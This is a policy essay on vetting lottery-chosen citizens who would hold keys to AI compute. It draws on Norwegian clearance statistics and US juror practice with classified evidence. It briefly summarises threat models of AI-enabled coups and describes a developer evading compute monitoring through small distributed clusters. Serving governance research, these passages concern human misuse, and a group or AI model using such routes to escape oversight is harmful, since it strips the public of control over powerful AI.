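# Background Checks for Randomly Chosen Citizens Who Hold Keys to AI Compute

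## What would a citizen keyholder do, and why check her background?

AI compute means the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI models, and the data centres that house the chips. It is probably the easiest ingredient of advanced AI for a government to control. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual reasons: large training runs use so much power that outsiders can detect them, export controls can keep the best chips from particular buyers, and regulators can measure how much computation a training run uses. Many proposals for controlling AI therefore start with the hardware.

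Under some proposals, several keyholders would each have a cryptographic key, and a protected use of AI compute, such as a very large training run, would begin only once enough of them had approved it, so no single person could unlock it. The keyholders might be governments, regulators or auditors. They might also include lay keyholders, who are ordinary citizens, possibly chosen by lottery, who hold no public office, do not work for an AI company and have no special expertise. Whether lay keyholders should have to pass a security check first is an awkward question, because the agencies that run the checks belong to the state, and the keys are meant partly to restrain the state.

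No country has lay keyholders over AI compute, so the evidence comes from people whose jobs are similar but not the same. Jurors, grand jurors, judges and members of intelligence oversight bodies all handle secrets or check the state in other settings.

### How a compute key would work

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) describes the idea as sharing out a metaphorical "start switch". A developer who wants to begin a large run submits the workload for approval. Each keyholder who agrees signs it with her private key, producing a signature that only she could have made and that a chip can verify. The chips, which their makers would have to modify, do not run the workload until every keyholder has signed, so each keyholder has a veto. Other versions require only some of the keyholders to sign, so the scheme can still work when a member is absent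 or refuses.

Sastry and colleagues cite the precedent of the permissive action link, a lock on nuclear weapons that takes more than one authorised person to open. The people who operate these locks are military personnel and officials, so the precedent supports dividing a key but gives little support for handing a share to a member of the public.

A lock of this kind could also apply after training begins. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) covers "model locking", in which the chips encrypt a model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that make up the model) so that nobody can release the model without a decryption key. Several parties could hold that key jointly, but the developer could still misuse the model on its own premises. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a more general design, which adds a second processor inside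 a tamper-proof enclosure to enforce rules about what the AI chip may do. Anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could set those rules.

The most concrete recent scheme is in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The United States and a few allies would run a joint project, and all the keyholders would be states. Each founding government would hold part of the encrypted weights, two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to decrypting them, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centres. These locks are there in case the United States, which would have 52% of the votes and half of the data centres, tries to take over the project.

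### Why anyone would want one

The case for dividing control rests largely on a worry about coups. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that even dictators need soldiers to follow orders and civil servants to turn up for work, and that their plans fail if enough of these people refuse. AI systems able to do those jobs would remove that check, and a small group with sole use of the most capable systems might then seize power, even in an established democracy. The paper considers leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely to attempt this. Its proposed remedies include requiring several parties to approve access to models that lack safeguards, and spreading authority over what developers build and deploy more widely among independent boards, employees, companies and governments. Giving keys to citizens chosen by lottery would go further, and other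 people have proposed it for other reasons.

Those reasons are mostly about accountability. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, complains that a handful of executives and officials make high-stakes decisions in private, and cites a poll in which 63% of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction until safeguards are in place. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, describes how the AI company Anthropic declined to release its most capable model in April 2026 and instead offered it to about 50 vetted partners. Stanger allows that this may have been the responsible course, but objects that one private firm made the decision alone.

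Sastry and colleagues note that dividing a key makes reckless action by one party harder but also gives a great deal of power to everyone who can say no. They call the idea speculative and think only extreme circumstances might justify it.

### How far the technology has got

Ansari surveyed 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI and rated each on a four-point scale, from deployable today to speculative. Multi-party control of training runs received the lowest rating, which is for concepts without a clear path to implementation. There is no prototype, and nobody has settled how to manage the keys, what should happen when a signatory fails to respond, or how much delay the signing would add. Ansari also lists the choice of signatories as an open question, to which lay keyholders could be one answer.

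The hardware would be slow to arrive even if governments wanted it. For a related device, a tamper-resistant meter on the chip itself, Ansari reports an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then four more years before enough chips carried it. In the meantime, the lock may become less effective. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes how a developer could spread a dangerous training run over many small, unmonitored clusters, and Ansari notes that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. A panel holding keys to the largest data centres would control only the work that needs those data centres, however carefully its members had been checked.

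### Why choose by lottery

Random selection, or sortition, means filling a public role by lottery from the population or from a list of eligible people. Classical Athens chose a large majority of its public officials by lottery from citizens who had volunteered, according to Scientific American's *Citizens’ Assemblies Are Upgrading Democracy*. The modern form is the citizens' assembly, a group of randomly chosen people who study a question, discuss it and make recommendations. DemocracyNext, which promotes these assemblies, cites an OECD count of almost 600 by November 2021.

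Some groups of randomly chosen citizens have dealt with technical subjects. In 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry used a text-message lottery to recruit 447 people to discuss how online platforms should handle deepfake investment scams. Many initially favoured compulsory transparency for algorithms, but Stanger reports that support for it dropped by 27.5 points after they weighed the trade-offs. This is decent evidence that ordinary people will change their minds about a technical policy when they have enough time and information. It provides little evidence about whether they would keep secrets, since the participants were advising on an open question of public policy and held no keys.

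Most proposals for AI have followed the same model. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) argues for a citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, to decide how fast the most advanced AI should develop. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans who would serve for two years after three months of briefing. They would select the "constitutions" (documents that set out a model's values) that AI companies must adopt if they want federal contracts. Frazier's councillors would have real influence but no cryptographic control.

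The published design closest to a lay keyholder comes from outside AI. *TCCB Cloud*, by the Trustless Computing Association, describes a data storage service whose server rooms nobody may enter without the approval of at least five randomly chosen citizens and a local attorney. Every three months a lottery picks 15 people, who receive instruction. When a government asks for access to someone's data, the organisers call ten of the 15 at random and start as soon as five have arrived. In an extreme case, a qualified majority of the group could destroy all the sensitive data in the room. The association's *Our Journey* traces the idea to a 2007 blog post.

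The association specifies a "vetted" attorney but does not require vetting for the citizens. That may be reasonable, because it gives them a narrow task. They mainly establish whether a court order is authentic and whether the request has followed due process. They do not weigh the evidence behind it, which the authorities often could not lawfully show them. Someone deciding whether a training run is too dangerous to start would almost certainly have to see and weigh the evidence.

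A lottery is attractive for this purpose because nobody picks the members. A president who appoints keyholders can appoint friends, and so can a company. With a lottery there is nobody to lobby and, until the draw, nobody to bribe. The abstract of a talk on selection methods, *Algorithms for fair, manipulation-robust, and transparent sortition*, lists this resistance to subversion among the method's ideals, alongside an equal chance for everyone eligible and a panel that resembles the population. It adds that most modern lotteries cannot compel anyone to serve, and that the people who agree differ from those who decline, so the organisers have to correct for the difference. If keyholders were volunteers, a group with an interest in the outcome could also encourage its own people to put their names down.

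### A panel of twelve

Suppose a country's law requires a citizens' panel to consent before any training run above a certain size can start in its data centres. A lottery picks twelve adults from the register of citizens to serve for a fixed term, and each receives a key. A company or ministry that wants to start a run has to persuade nine of them to sign, so any four can block it by declining. These numbers are illustrative.

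Sastry and colleagues point out that people with votes and vetoes over a run, like the twelve, need to know its relevant features, and that some of those features are sensitive. A rival company or state could learn from them how much money and computing power it would need to copy the result. Sastry and colleagues suggest limiting very carefully what the voters see and, where possible, using zero-knowledge proofs, which show cryptographically that a claim is true without revealing the data behind it. That might work for a claim such as "this run stays below the agreed size", but it is harder to see how it would work for a judgement that the resulting model will be safe.

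The twelve may also want information that the government keeps secret. An American executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement under which AI companies give the government up to 30 days of early access to certain models. Stanger reports that the National Security Agency uses a classified testing process to decide which models are covered, and that the government will not publish the detailed rules. If the twelve sat in the United States and asked what the government's testers had found, the answer might well be classified, and governments normally show classified information only to people with a security clearance.

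### Three kinds of check

People who say that keyholders "should be checked" can mean very different things. An eligibility check compares a person with a short public list of disqualifying facts, such as being under age, not being a citizen, or having a type of conviction named in the law. Anyone who knows the facts can work out whether she is eligible, and two honest clerks should reach the same answer.

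A conflict-of-interest check covers her ties to the decision in front of her. She may work for the company that wants to train the model, have a brother on its board, or own shares in its competitor. Often she only has to sit out that vote and can return for the next one.

A security clearance is an official decision that a person may be trusted with classified information, made after an investigation of her life, including her finances and foreign contacts. The security service, the state agency that investigates espionage, subversion and terrorism, usually supplies the information. A clearance authority, which may be the same agency, makes the decision. Two honest officials could easily disagree about a clearance, because they are predicting how someone will behave. "Vetting" is a broader term for any investigation of a person's background that goes beyond an eligibility check. It includes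 a clearance, and also a conflict check if someone investigates instead of relying on her answers.

Eligibility rules cause little controversy if the list is short and the legislature wrote it before the draw. The more judgement a check involves, the more it lets somebody choose the panel, which the random draw was meant to prevent.

### What could go wrong with an unchecked member

The most obvious danger is a leak. A single member can cause one, whatever the threshold, even without meaning any harm. She could talk to her husband, or keep her notes on a phone that someone has hacked.

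She could also sell her vote. A company that has spent billions on a data centre has a motive to buy approval, and a competitor has a motive to buy a refusal. A refusal is cheaper to buy because it takes four members, while approval takes nine. A foreign state might want either outcome, or only the documents. The lottery might pick someone already working for that state, though this is unlikely in a draw from a whole population. The state might also wait for the names and then approach a member.

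Unlike a member who gives in to greed, one who gives in to pressure may have done nothing wrong. She may have debts, relatives in a country whose government is prepared to threaten them, or an affair she wants to keep private. Investigators look for these vulnerabilities in advance, but they cannot foresee threats made during her term, when holding a key makes her a target. Some failures are also unrelated to her background. She may be lazy or out of her depth, or she may not answer when the panel needs her signature.

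### The dilemma

A full check is easy to justify. The state investigates even junior employees before it shows them classified papers, and these twelve people would see papers at least as sensitive while also holding power over one of the most consequential technologies. If one of them turned out to be a foreign agent or to have a history of fraud, the damage would go beyond a single vote. Companies would stop giving the panel candid information, and a government that already disliked the arrangement would have a strong reason to abolish it.

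But someone has to do the checking, and the obvious candidate is the security service, which is part of the executive. If the service can refuse people chosen by the lottery, it decides which of them may serve, and it could keep refusing until it had twelve that it liked. Even an honest service that is wary of foreign relatives, money trouble and political activism might produce a panel with a smaller share of immigrants, poor people and dissenters than the country has. Dissenters are presumably some of the people one would want on the panel when a government asks to use AI in a way that it should not. The service's reasons would often be secret, too, so an outsider could not tell whether a refusal was justified.

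Stanger makes a related complaint about Facebook, which created an Oversight Board in 2020 to review its content decisions but kept control over what the board could review. In January 2025 the company rewrote its speech rules without consulting the board. A security service that vetted keyholders would likewise help shape its own supervisor, though the parallel is loose because the service would control who sat on the panel, not what the panel could decide.

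How much this matters depends on whom the panel is meant to restrain. If the twelve only had to restrain private companies, vetting by the security service would be a nuisance and perhaps unjust to the people it rejected, but the service would have no special stake in the votes. If they must also stop a head of state from using the country's AI compute against its own political system, the service that vets them answers to the person they may one day have to refuse.

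## What does a security clearance check look for, and how much does it catch?

Norway is a good country for studying how clearances work. Its law lists what officials may hold against a person, and its parliament elects the seven-member EOS Committee, which inspects the security services' files and publishes its criticisms. The committee's members need top-level clearances themselves. Britain checks people in a similar way but releases much less about the results.

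### The procedure

Norway's Security Act (available in English on the Cyber Policy Portal) requires a clearance for anyone who is to see information classified CONFIDENTIAL or above, except members of parliament, ministers and Supreme Court judges. The employer requests the clearance, and the person fills in a form about her life and consents to the check. In *Sikkerhetsklarering og rettssikkerhet*, an article on clearance and legal protection, Graver (2021) argues that her consent cannot by itself justify the check, because she does not learn why her employer opened the case and is also agreeing to inquiries about other people and to the use of sources she will never hear about. A lay keyholder has no employer in the ordinary sense, so the request would presumably come from whatever office ran the panel.

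The National Security Authority (NSM), which is responsible for vetting, then searches official registers. It can also ask the Police Security Service (PST), Norway's domestic security service, for anything in its files. Investigators may contact workplaces, references and other public bodies, and at the SECRET level or higher they may look into a spouse or other close relations. Officials often need more information than the registers contain. *Årsrapport 2025*, the annual report of the civil clearance authority (Sivil klareringsmyndighet), records over 1,700 cases that year in which they sought more. They wrote to the police, the immigration authorities and credit agencies, and in some cases sought medical information.

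If doubts remain, the clearance authority has to interview the person. The civil authority held 141 interviews in 2025, when it closed 9,837 cases. In Britain, by contrast, everyone who applies for Developed Vetting (DV), the usual clearance for regular access to top secret material, has a long interview about money, relationships and habits.

The authority can grant the clearance, refuse it, or grant it with conditions, such as limiting it to one job or requiring the holder to report travel to certain countries. A refusal starts a "quarantine" of up to five years, during which nobody can normally put the candidate forward again. If the clearance is granted, the head of the organisation must still hold a further interview and authorise the candidate before she gets access.

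Someone who fails is entitled to reasons, but the authority leaves out anything that could reveal its sources or matters relevant to national security. If it has left something out, she can consult a specially appointed lawyer with a top-level clearance, who sees the missing facts and advises her on whether to appeal. She has three weeks to appeal. The authority that refused her reconsiders the case first, and then NSM does. In 2025 the civil authority reconsidered 47 decisions and changed five, and three of those changes only shortened the quarantine. Graver thinks the secrecy of sources is the biggest problem for legal protection, because where it also applies in court, the judges cannot test the facts behind the refusal.

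Appeals to NSM took 393 days on average in 2024, according to the EOS Committee's report for that year. A keyholder with a two-year term who won an appeal after 393 days would have missed more than half the term. The wait has since become shorter, but the committee also found ten cases in which the quarantine ran out before NSM decided the appeal.

In Britain, a DV clearance must be fully renewed after seven years, and "aftercare" checks in between look for changes in the holder's circumstances, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023). A keyholder would probably leave the panel before any renewal, so aftercare would matter more, as would Norway's rule that cleared people must immediately report relevant changes in their lives.

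### Facts and judgements

Norwegian officials decide whether there are reasonable grounds to doubt someone's suitability, based on her reliability, loyalty and judgement. The Act lists fifteen kinds of circumstance that they may consider. Some are facts that a clerk could look up or record, such as a conviction, a previous breach of security rules, or a refusal to attend the interview. Others require a prediction, including finances that "might tempt" her to act against national security, illness that may reduce her judgement, threats that someone might make against her or her family, and ties with other countries. The last item is any other circumstance that gives reason to fear she might act against national security, so officials have broad discretion.

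Officials have to predict behavior even from the factual items. If a credit agency reports that a woman owes two million kroner, officials must still judge whether she would sell a document to pay it off. Doubt also counts against her, because one listed reason for refusal is that officials cannot find out enough about her past.

The Act bars officials from counting lawful political activity or other lawful participation in society against anyone, and even from collecting information about lawful political engagement. A citizens' panel would need a rule like this, but it doesn't always work. The EOS Committee's *Annual report for 2025* (2026) describes a case in which NSM included a person's lawful social engagement in its assessment and did not interview the person about apparent inconsistencies elsewhere in the file. NSM at first disagreed with the committee's criticism, then reconsidered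 the case and reached the same result.

### How many people fail, and how long it takes

Few people fail a security clearance check. The civil authority decided 8,466 cases in 2025 and refused 147 people outright (1.7%). Another 127 received a clearance with conditions or at a lower level than their employer had requested.

I would not expect a lottery to produce such a low rate, if only because of who is in the Norwegian figures.

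Those people had wanted secret work, and an employer had already chosen them for it. A lottery would also reach people with heavy debts, drinking problems or long gaps in their records who would never have applied for such a job. The refusal rate among keyholders chosen by lottery might well be several times higher.

Comparable British figures are hard to find. In the ICO's *Decision notice* (2025), the Information Commissioner, who rules on freedom of information disputes, allowed the Cabinet Office to cite national security as grounds for withholding figures on vetting applications and outcomes. A country that followed this practice could vet its keyholders without the public learning what share failed.

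A straightforward security clearance at the Norwegian civil authority took 37 days on average in 2025, and a demanding one took 246. Britain's vetting agency aims to complete 85% of Developed Vetting (DV) cases within 95 days, but the National Audit Office found that it did so for only 7% in April 2022 and 54% that November, when renewals were taking 255 days. The agency has apparently improved since. Parallel Parliament's *Vetting* (2025) reports that a minister told Parliament in November 2025 that it continued to meet its agreed targets. Applicants may also have to wait for a further decision after the agency finishes. ONR's *Developed Vetting (DV) Clearance Applications* (2024) says the nuclear regulator allows itself another 95 days to reach its own.

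The organisers of a panel could hold the draw nine months early so that more people have time to be cleared, but this would also give anyone who wanted to bribe or threaten the members nine months to find out who they were.

### People with ties to other countries

Sivil klareringsmyndighet reports that even people who end up with the clearance they need wait considerably longer if officials have to consider foreign ties and gaps in their history. This is partly because officials normally want security-relevant information covering the past ten years, and they can get it only from Norway's own records or from countries with which Norway has a security agreement. Someone who spent six of those years in a country without an agreement may have done nothing wrong, but officials can't confirm it.

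That explains some of the difference, but officials have also treated similar people differently. For its *Special report to the Storting on differing practices in security clearance cases* (2019), the EOS Committee reviewed about 400 decisions from 2015 and picked out 19 about people who were citizens of both Norway and another country. Eleven had received a clearance and eight had not. The committee had started from all of that year's refusals but only some of the approvals, so these figures don't give the actual refusal rate. Some of the eight had ties to a country comparable to those of people who had been cleared.

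None of the eight had been given a security interview. In most of these cases, officials had relied only on the form and the register searches. These revealed facts such as the person's birthplace and passports, but officials had not asked what those ties meant to her. NSM agreed that six of the eight cases lacked enough information for a proper individual assessment. At first it saw no point in reopening decisions more than two years old. When the committee pressed it, NSM accepted that the errors might have affected the outcome and that the decisions were invalid. By then the six had spent years under a five-year quarantine.

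A foreign spouse can have a similar effect. The committee compared seven people whose partners were foreign nationals with too little recorded history. Officials had cleared five of the seven and refused two. The best-known case involves Jon Nicolaisen, the deputy governor of Norway's central bank. Graver recounts that Nicolaisen had to leave his post in December 2020 after the authorities did not renew his clearance, because his wife was a Chinese citizen living in China.

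The security service, PST, has sometimes been too lenient with its own staff. In its report for 2025, the EOS Committee found that PST had accepted more risk from gaps in people's histories than other authorities did, and had in some cases given weight to how useful the person was to its operations. PST said that it had since corrected this. A security service would probably not have a similar operational reason to accept risk from a citizen whose job was to say no to the government.

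The worst figures concern people who never received a decision. The armed forces postpone national service for conscripts with foreign ties to allow time for clearance, but between June 2020 and August 2023 they withdrew the clearance requests for 290 of these conscripts because the clearance authority had not decided in time. The EOS Committee examined 314 files on them and found that in 164 the officials had only received the form and the register data. The armed forces cancelled another 115 call-ups for the same reason in 2024 and 105 in 2025, although they offered most of these people a role that needed no clearance.

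Those cancellations don't count as refusals. In 2025 the armed forces' clearance authority made 76 negative decisions on clearance requests, including conditional clearances, so more conscripts lost their places because of delays than because the authority refused or restricted their clearance. A panel that published only its refusal rate could therefore look much fairer than it was.

Juristforbundet's *Økt sikkerhet som gir mindre beredskap?* (2025), a submission from the Norwegian lawyers' association, complains of an unintended but systematic exclusion of people with multicultural backgrounds. The association is an interest group, and the Norwegian reports do not give refusal rates by ethnic background, so they do not show how large the effect is. But the record on delay does support the complaint.

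The government wants a joint directorate for civilian and military clearances, according to a consultation paper from Regjeringen, and parliament voted for the necessary change in the law in June 2026 (Stortinget, *Lovvedtak 81*, 2026). PST and the Intelligence Service would keep their own clearance authorities. A merger may improve consistency, but probably not enough on its own, since NSM told the committee in 2018 that practice seemed to vary even within a single authority.

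### What this would do to a representative panel

As an invented example, suppose that 20% of a country's adults have close ties abroad, and that 10% of them fail the check, compared with 2% of everyone else. People with close foreign ties would then make up 18.7% of those who passed, a change too small to notice on a panel of twelve.

Suppose instead that the check refuses nobody, but half of the people with foreign ties are still waiting when the panel has to start, while everyone else has an answer. The share of people with foreign ties falls from 20% to 11%, or from 2.4 seats in twelve to 1.3. Delay could therefore distort a panel more than refusals do. The organisers could reserve seats for people with foreign ties and draw replacements from the same group, but the replacements would be those whose lives were easiest to check. For example, a woman who came from Iran as a baby might replace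 one who came five years ago.

Some people would also drop out before anyone checked them. A citizen who had never wanted the job might reasonably refuse to let officials read about her debts, health and family. Nobody knows how many would refuse, because the existing figures cover people who stood to gain a job.

### Does it catch the right people?

Several of the most damaging spies of the past half-century held clearances. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow from 1985 until his arrest in 1994 and passed two lie-detector tests during that time. Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 to 2001 while working for the FBI, which investigates espionage. Both had worked at their agencies for years before they started spying, so even a perfect check when they were hired might have found nothing.

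Ana Montes is a clearer failure of initial vetting, because she was already working for Cuba when she joined the US Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985. She stayed there until her arrest in 2001. Jack Teixeira, an airman who shared classified documents in an online chat group in 2022 and 2023, had a top secret clearance even though local police had earlier refused him a firearms permit over remarks he made at school.

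Edward Snowden, the contractor who in 2013 leaked documents about American surveillance, is harder to classify. He had a clearance and broke its terms, but said he did it because he thought the surveillance was wrong. A check good enough to exclude everyone like him might also exclude people who would refuse to sign when a government asked for something improper.

These cases show that clearances fail, but not how often. Millions of people have held clearances without, as far as anyone knows, betraying a secret, and there is no count of the spies whom vetting has kept out. Sivil klareringsmyndighet says its refusals help reduce the risk from insiders. That is plausible, but the agency counts vulnerabilities rather than prevented leaks. Nobody checks whether the people it refused would have leaked anything, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

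Deterrence is even harder to measure. Some people with something to hide presumably never apply for sensitive jobs. The Norwegian figures may show some of this effect, since in 31 of the 239 cases that ended without any clearance in 2025, the person stopped supplying information partway through. But some of them may just have found another job or become fed up with the questions. Deterrence would also work differently in a lottery. If people volunteered for the list, a check might discourage a foreign agent from signing up, but in a draw from the whole population it could not discourage him until he was selected.

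### A worked example

Even a fairly accurate check refuses mostly harmless people when threats are rare. Suppose 20 of 10,000 citizens are threats, meaning that they would leak or sell their votes if they got the chance. A check that catches 60% of threats and wrongly refuses 5% of everyone else would catch 12 threats and miss 8. It would also refuse 499 of the 9,980 harmless people, so only 12 of the 511 people refused, or 2.3%, would be threats.

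All of these rates are assumptions, and nobody has good estimates of the first two. The table changes one of them at a time.

| Assumption changed | People refused | Threats among them | Threats as a share of refusals | Threats who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 511 | 12 | 2.3% | 8 |
| The check catches 90% of threats | 517 | 18 | 3.5% | 2 |
| The check catches 30% of threats | 505 | 6 | 1.2% | 14 |
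| It wrongly refuses 1.7% of the rest | 182 | 12 | 6.6% | 8 |
| There are 100 threats in 10,000 | 555 | 60 | 10.8% | 40 |
| There are 2 threats in 10,000 | 501 | about 1 | 0.2% | about 1 |

The 1.7% in the fourth row is the Norwegian civil authority's refusal rate for security clearances in 2025, used here as if every refusal were a mistake. Catching more threats barely changes the share of refusals that are justified, because harmless people far outnumber threats. For half of the refusals to be justified in the original example, the check could wrongly refuse only about one in 830 harmless people.

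A clearance official could fairly object to the word "wrongly". Her job is to refuse people about whom there is reasonable doubt, and she does not claim that each of them is a traitor. An employer can usually find another candidate, so a mistaken refusal does the organisation little harm. It does more harm to a representative panel, because the people officials doubt are part of the population the panel is supposed to represent.

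The example also gives a rough estimate for a panel of twelve. The check would lower the chance that a random draw from these 10,000 people includes at least one threat from about 2.4% to about 1.0%. In 47% of draws, it would also refuse at least one of the first twelve people, nearly always someone harmless.

How much this improvement matters depends on what the threat can do. For leaks, cutting the risk by more than half could matter a good deal if the papers are very sensitive. For blocked training runs it matters very little, because the chance of randomly drawing four people who already pose a threat is less than one in 100 million even without a check. Bribes and threats after the draw are a more likely route to four votes, and the check can't catch them because it has already been done.

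## How are jurors and grand jurors checked in the United States?

Background checks are most useful for preventing leaks, but American courts sometimes show classified documents to jurors nobody has investigated. These jurors are chosen at random and hold no office, so their record is probably the best available evidence of how unvetted citizens treat secrets.

### Trial jurors who see classified evidence

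People accused of spying or leaking have a right to a jury trial, and the evidence against them is often classified. The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 sets out how federal criminal courts handle such evidence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Protecting Classified Information and the Rights of Criminal Defendants* (2016), Congress passed the Act largely because of "graymail", in which a defendant threatens to reveal secrets in court unless the government drops the charges.

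The Act required the Chief Justice to write security procedures for the courts. The current version, which CustomsMobile reproduces, took effect in January 2011. Law clerks, court reporters and other staff need a clearance under the executive branch's usual standards before they see anything classified. Defence lawyers generally need one too, because judges can restrict classified material to cleared members of the defence team. Federal judges with life tenure do not need one. The procedures also do not require "an investigation or security clearance of the members of a jury", and they may not interfere with jurors' access to classified evidence at the trial.

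The Chief Justice gave no reasons for exempting jurors from clearances. The most likely reason is that the executive branch both prosecutes the case and decides who gets a clearance, so a clearance requirement would let one side remove people from the jury. *Keeping Government Secrets* (Reagan 2013), a guide for judges, cites a 1990 appeal ruling that the executive may investigate court staff without violating the separation of powers, but court staff, unlike jurors, do not vote on the verdict. Time is probably another reason, since even a straightforward clearance can take longer than most trials.

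### How courts protect the secrets instead

Courts mostly protect secrets by controlling what jurors see. Before the trial, each side identifies the classified information it expects to use, and the judge holds a closed hearing to decide what is relevant and admissible. If the judge admits an item, the government can offer a substitute, either a summary or a formal admission of the facts the item would prove. The judge may accept the substitute only if it leaves the defendant with "substantially the same ability to make his defense". In a case about funding for Hamas, for example, the defendant said Israeli officers had tortured him into confessing. The government admitted that the officers were authorised to use hoods, handcuffs and shackles, so the jury did not need to see classified evidence on that point.

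If the judge rejects the substitute, the Attorney General can still block disclosure, but the judge can then strike out a witness's testimony, decide the disputed point against the government or dismiss the charges. A keyholder panel could impose a similar penalty by refusing to sign whenever a company or ministry withheld something important. Its members would still need someone like the judge to read the original and tell them whether the summary was fair.

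All this takes a lot of work. In *National Security Trials*, Ellis (2013) draws on his experience as a federal judge and thinks that the Act works well on the whole. But in the prosecution of Steven Rosen and Keith Weissman, two pro-Israel lobbyists accused of passing on defence secrets, he held 35 sealed hearings over 45 days and issued one 278-page order. The government dropped the case after more than three and a half years, which is longer than a company with an idle data centre would wait for an answer.

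Sometimes jurors need the original document rather than a substitute. For these cases, judges have devised the "silent witness rule", which gives the full document to the jurors, lawyers, judge and witness but not to the public. The witness points to a page and line, and uses labels such as "Country A" when speaking aloud. Courthouse News' *Jurors in CIA Leak Trial to See Secret Evidence* reports that a judge allowed this in the trial of Jeffrey Sterling, a former CIA officer accused of leaking to a New York Times reporter. In a 1986 espionage case, the court played secret recordings through headphones.

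Judges use the method sparingly because defendants have a right to a public trial. Parloff (2023) recounts in *A Primer on the Silent Witness Rule and United States v Trump* that prosecutors in the Rosen case wanted to use it for 36 documents and more than 18 minutes of recordings. Ellis refused, but later allowed it for four minutes and six seconds of one recording. When Parloff wrote, only one federal appeals court had approved the method, in a case where it took up about half an hour of a nine-day trial. A keyholder would probably read far more secret material than these jurors did.

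The procedures also advise judges to consider warning jurors not to disclose classified information. In the Hamas case, the judge wrote a separate instruction explaining why the lawyers would seem to avoid certain subjects. The instruction let the jurors decide how much weight to give the government's admissions. Between hearings, a security officer keeps the documents in a secure room or a safe. The officer is supposed to serve the court neutrally but comes from the Justice Department, which is also prosecuting the case.

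Courts have not always trusted these precautions. In 1977 a federal appeal court held that a commercial dispute between two defence contractors involved too much classified material for a jury. The judges chose to do without a jury rather than ask for the jurors to be vetted. A government nervous about showing secrets to lay keyholders might likewise prefer to take the decision away from them.

### Have jurors leaked?

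There is apparently no public record of an American juror leaking classified evidence. The nearest case is the 2020 trial of Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer accused of giving the agency's secrets to WikiLeaks. The judge removed a juror who had brought in outside information about the case. According to emptywheel's *The Joshua Schulte Jury Is Falling Apart* (2020), she then told a newspaper, while the others were still deliberating, that other jurors shared her doubts about the most serious charges. She is not known to have revealed any secret evidence.

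This record is encouraging, but it covers few jurors. Nobody seems to publish a count of those who have seen classified evidence. Suppose there have been 600, or fifty juries of twelve. If each juror had a 0.5% chance of leaking, there would still be about a 5% chance of no leaks among all 600, and a panel of twelve would have about a 6% chance of including at least one leaker. The true risk could be much lower, but a clean record of this size cannot show that. Most jurors also handle the evidence for days or weeks, not years, and the public would not hear about a leak that nobody traced.

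### When prosecutors check a juror themselves

Jurors are exempt from clearance, but prosecutors can still look them up, and many can search police databases that the defence cannot use. The New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Edwin Andujar* (2021) describes what happened when prosecutors ran such a search on one man.

Andujar was on trial for killing his roommate. One potential juror, F.G., was a Black man from Newark who worked for the public works department and coached football. He answered questions for about half an hour. Five or six of his close friends had been accused of crimes, and two of his cousins had been murdered. He said he could be fair. The prosecutors asked the judge to remove him, partly because he knew the "lingo" of the criminal justice system. The judge refused and said F.G. would make an impartial juror.

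The prosecutors then ran a criminal history check on F.G. but not on any other potential juror. They found two arrests that had not led to convictions and an outstanding warrant for simple assault. Neither disqualified him from serving. By the time the court resumed the next day, they had taken steps to have him arrested, and he lost his place on the panel. The authorities dropped the assault charge two months later, after the jury had convicted Andujar.

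The New Jersey Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction. It inferred that unconscious racial bias had affected how the prosecutors treated F.G., though it did not find that they had discriminated on purpose. The prosecutors could have used a peremptory challenge, which removes a potential juror without a stated reason, but the defence could then have asked the judge to examine whether race was the real motive. The prosecutors avoided that examination by checking F.G. and arranging his arrest.

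Under the court's new rules, anyone who wants to search a restricted government database for a juror's criminal history must first get the judge's permission. They must have a good-faith reason, specific to that juror, to believe the search will reveal something relevant that ordinary questioning would miss. A hunch is not enough, and neither is the fact that the juror distrusts the police, lives in a high-crime area, receives public benefits or is close to people accused of crimes. Both sides see the results, and the juror should generally get a chance to explain them. Once the jury is in place, the judge may allow a check only in compelling circumstances, so that nobody can use a check to change who is on the jury.

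The court wanted impartial jurors, but it also wanted both sides to have the same information, and it worried that people would avoid jury service if they expected a police check. New Jersey's courts have no means of running the searches themselves, so law enforcement still does that, but a judge decides whether to search. A keyholder panel could divide the work the same way.

These rules vary by state. Iowa also makes prosecutors get a court order, and several states make them share what they find. But courts in Georgia, Illinois, Virginia and some other states impose no such limits. England has also let the police and the security service check jurors.

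F.G.'s case shows the danger of selective checks more than of checks in general. The prosecutors chose their target after he gave answers they disliked. If everyone on a keyholder panel had the same check before taking office, nobody could use it to single out a troublesome member. Officials could still treat the same fact differently in two people's files, as Norwegian officials did with foreign ties. The rule about sitting jurors would also matter, because without it an agency could reopen a keyholder's file a week before an important vote.

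### Federal grand jurors

A federal grand jury decides whether there is enough evidence to charge someone with a serious crime. It has 16 to 23 members, and at least 12 must agree to the charge. It can sit for 18 months or longer. It meets in secret, without a judge or a defence lawyer in the room.

Grand jurors face only an eligibility check. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Grand Jury*, they must be adult citizens who have lived in the district for at least a year, know enough English, and are mentally and physically able to serve. People with pending felony charges are ineligible, and so are people with felony convictions unless they have regained their civil rights. The court selects names at random from a fair cross-section of the community. The law prohibits discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex, national origin or economic status.

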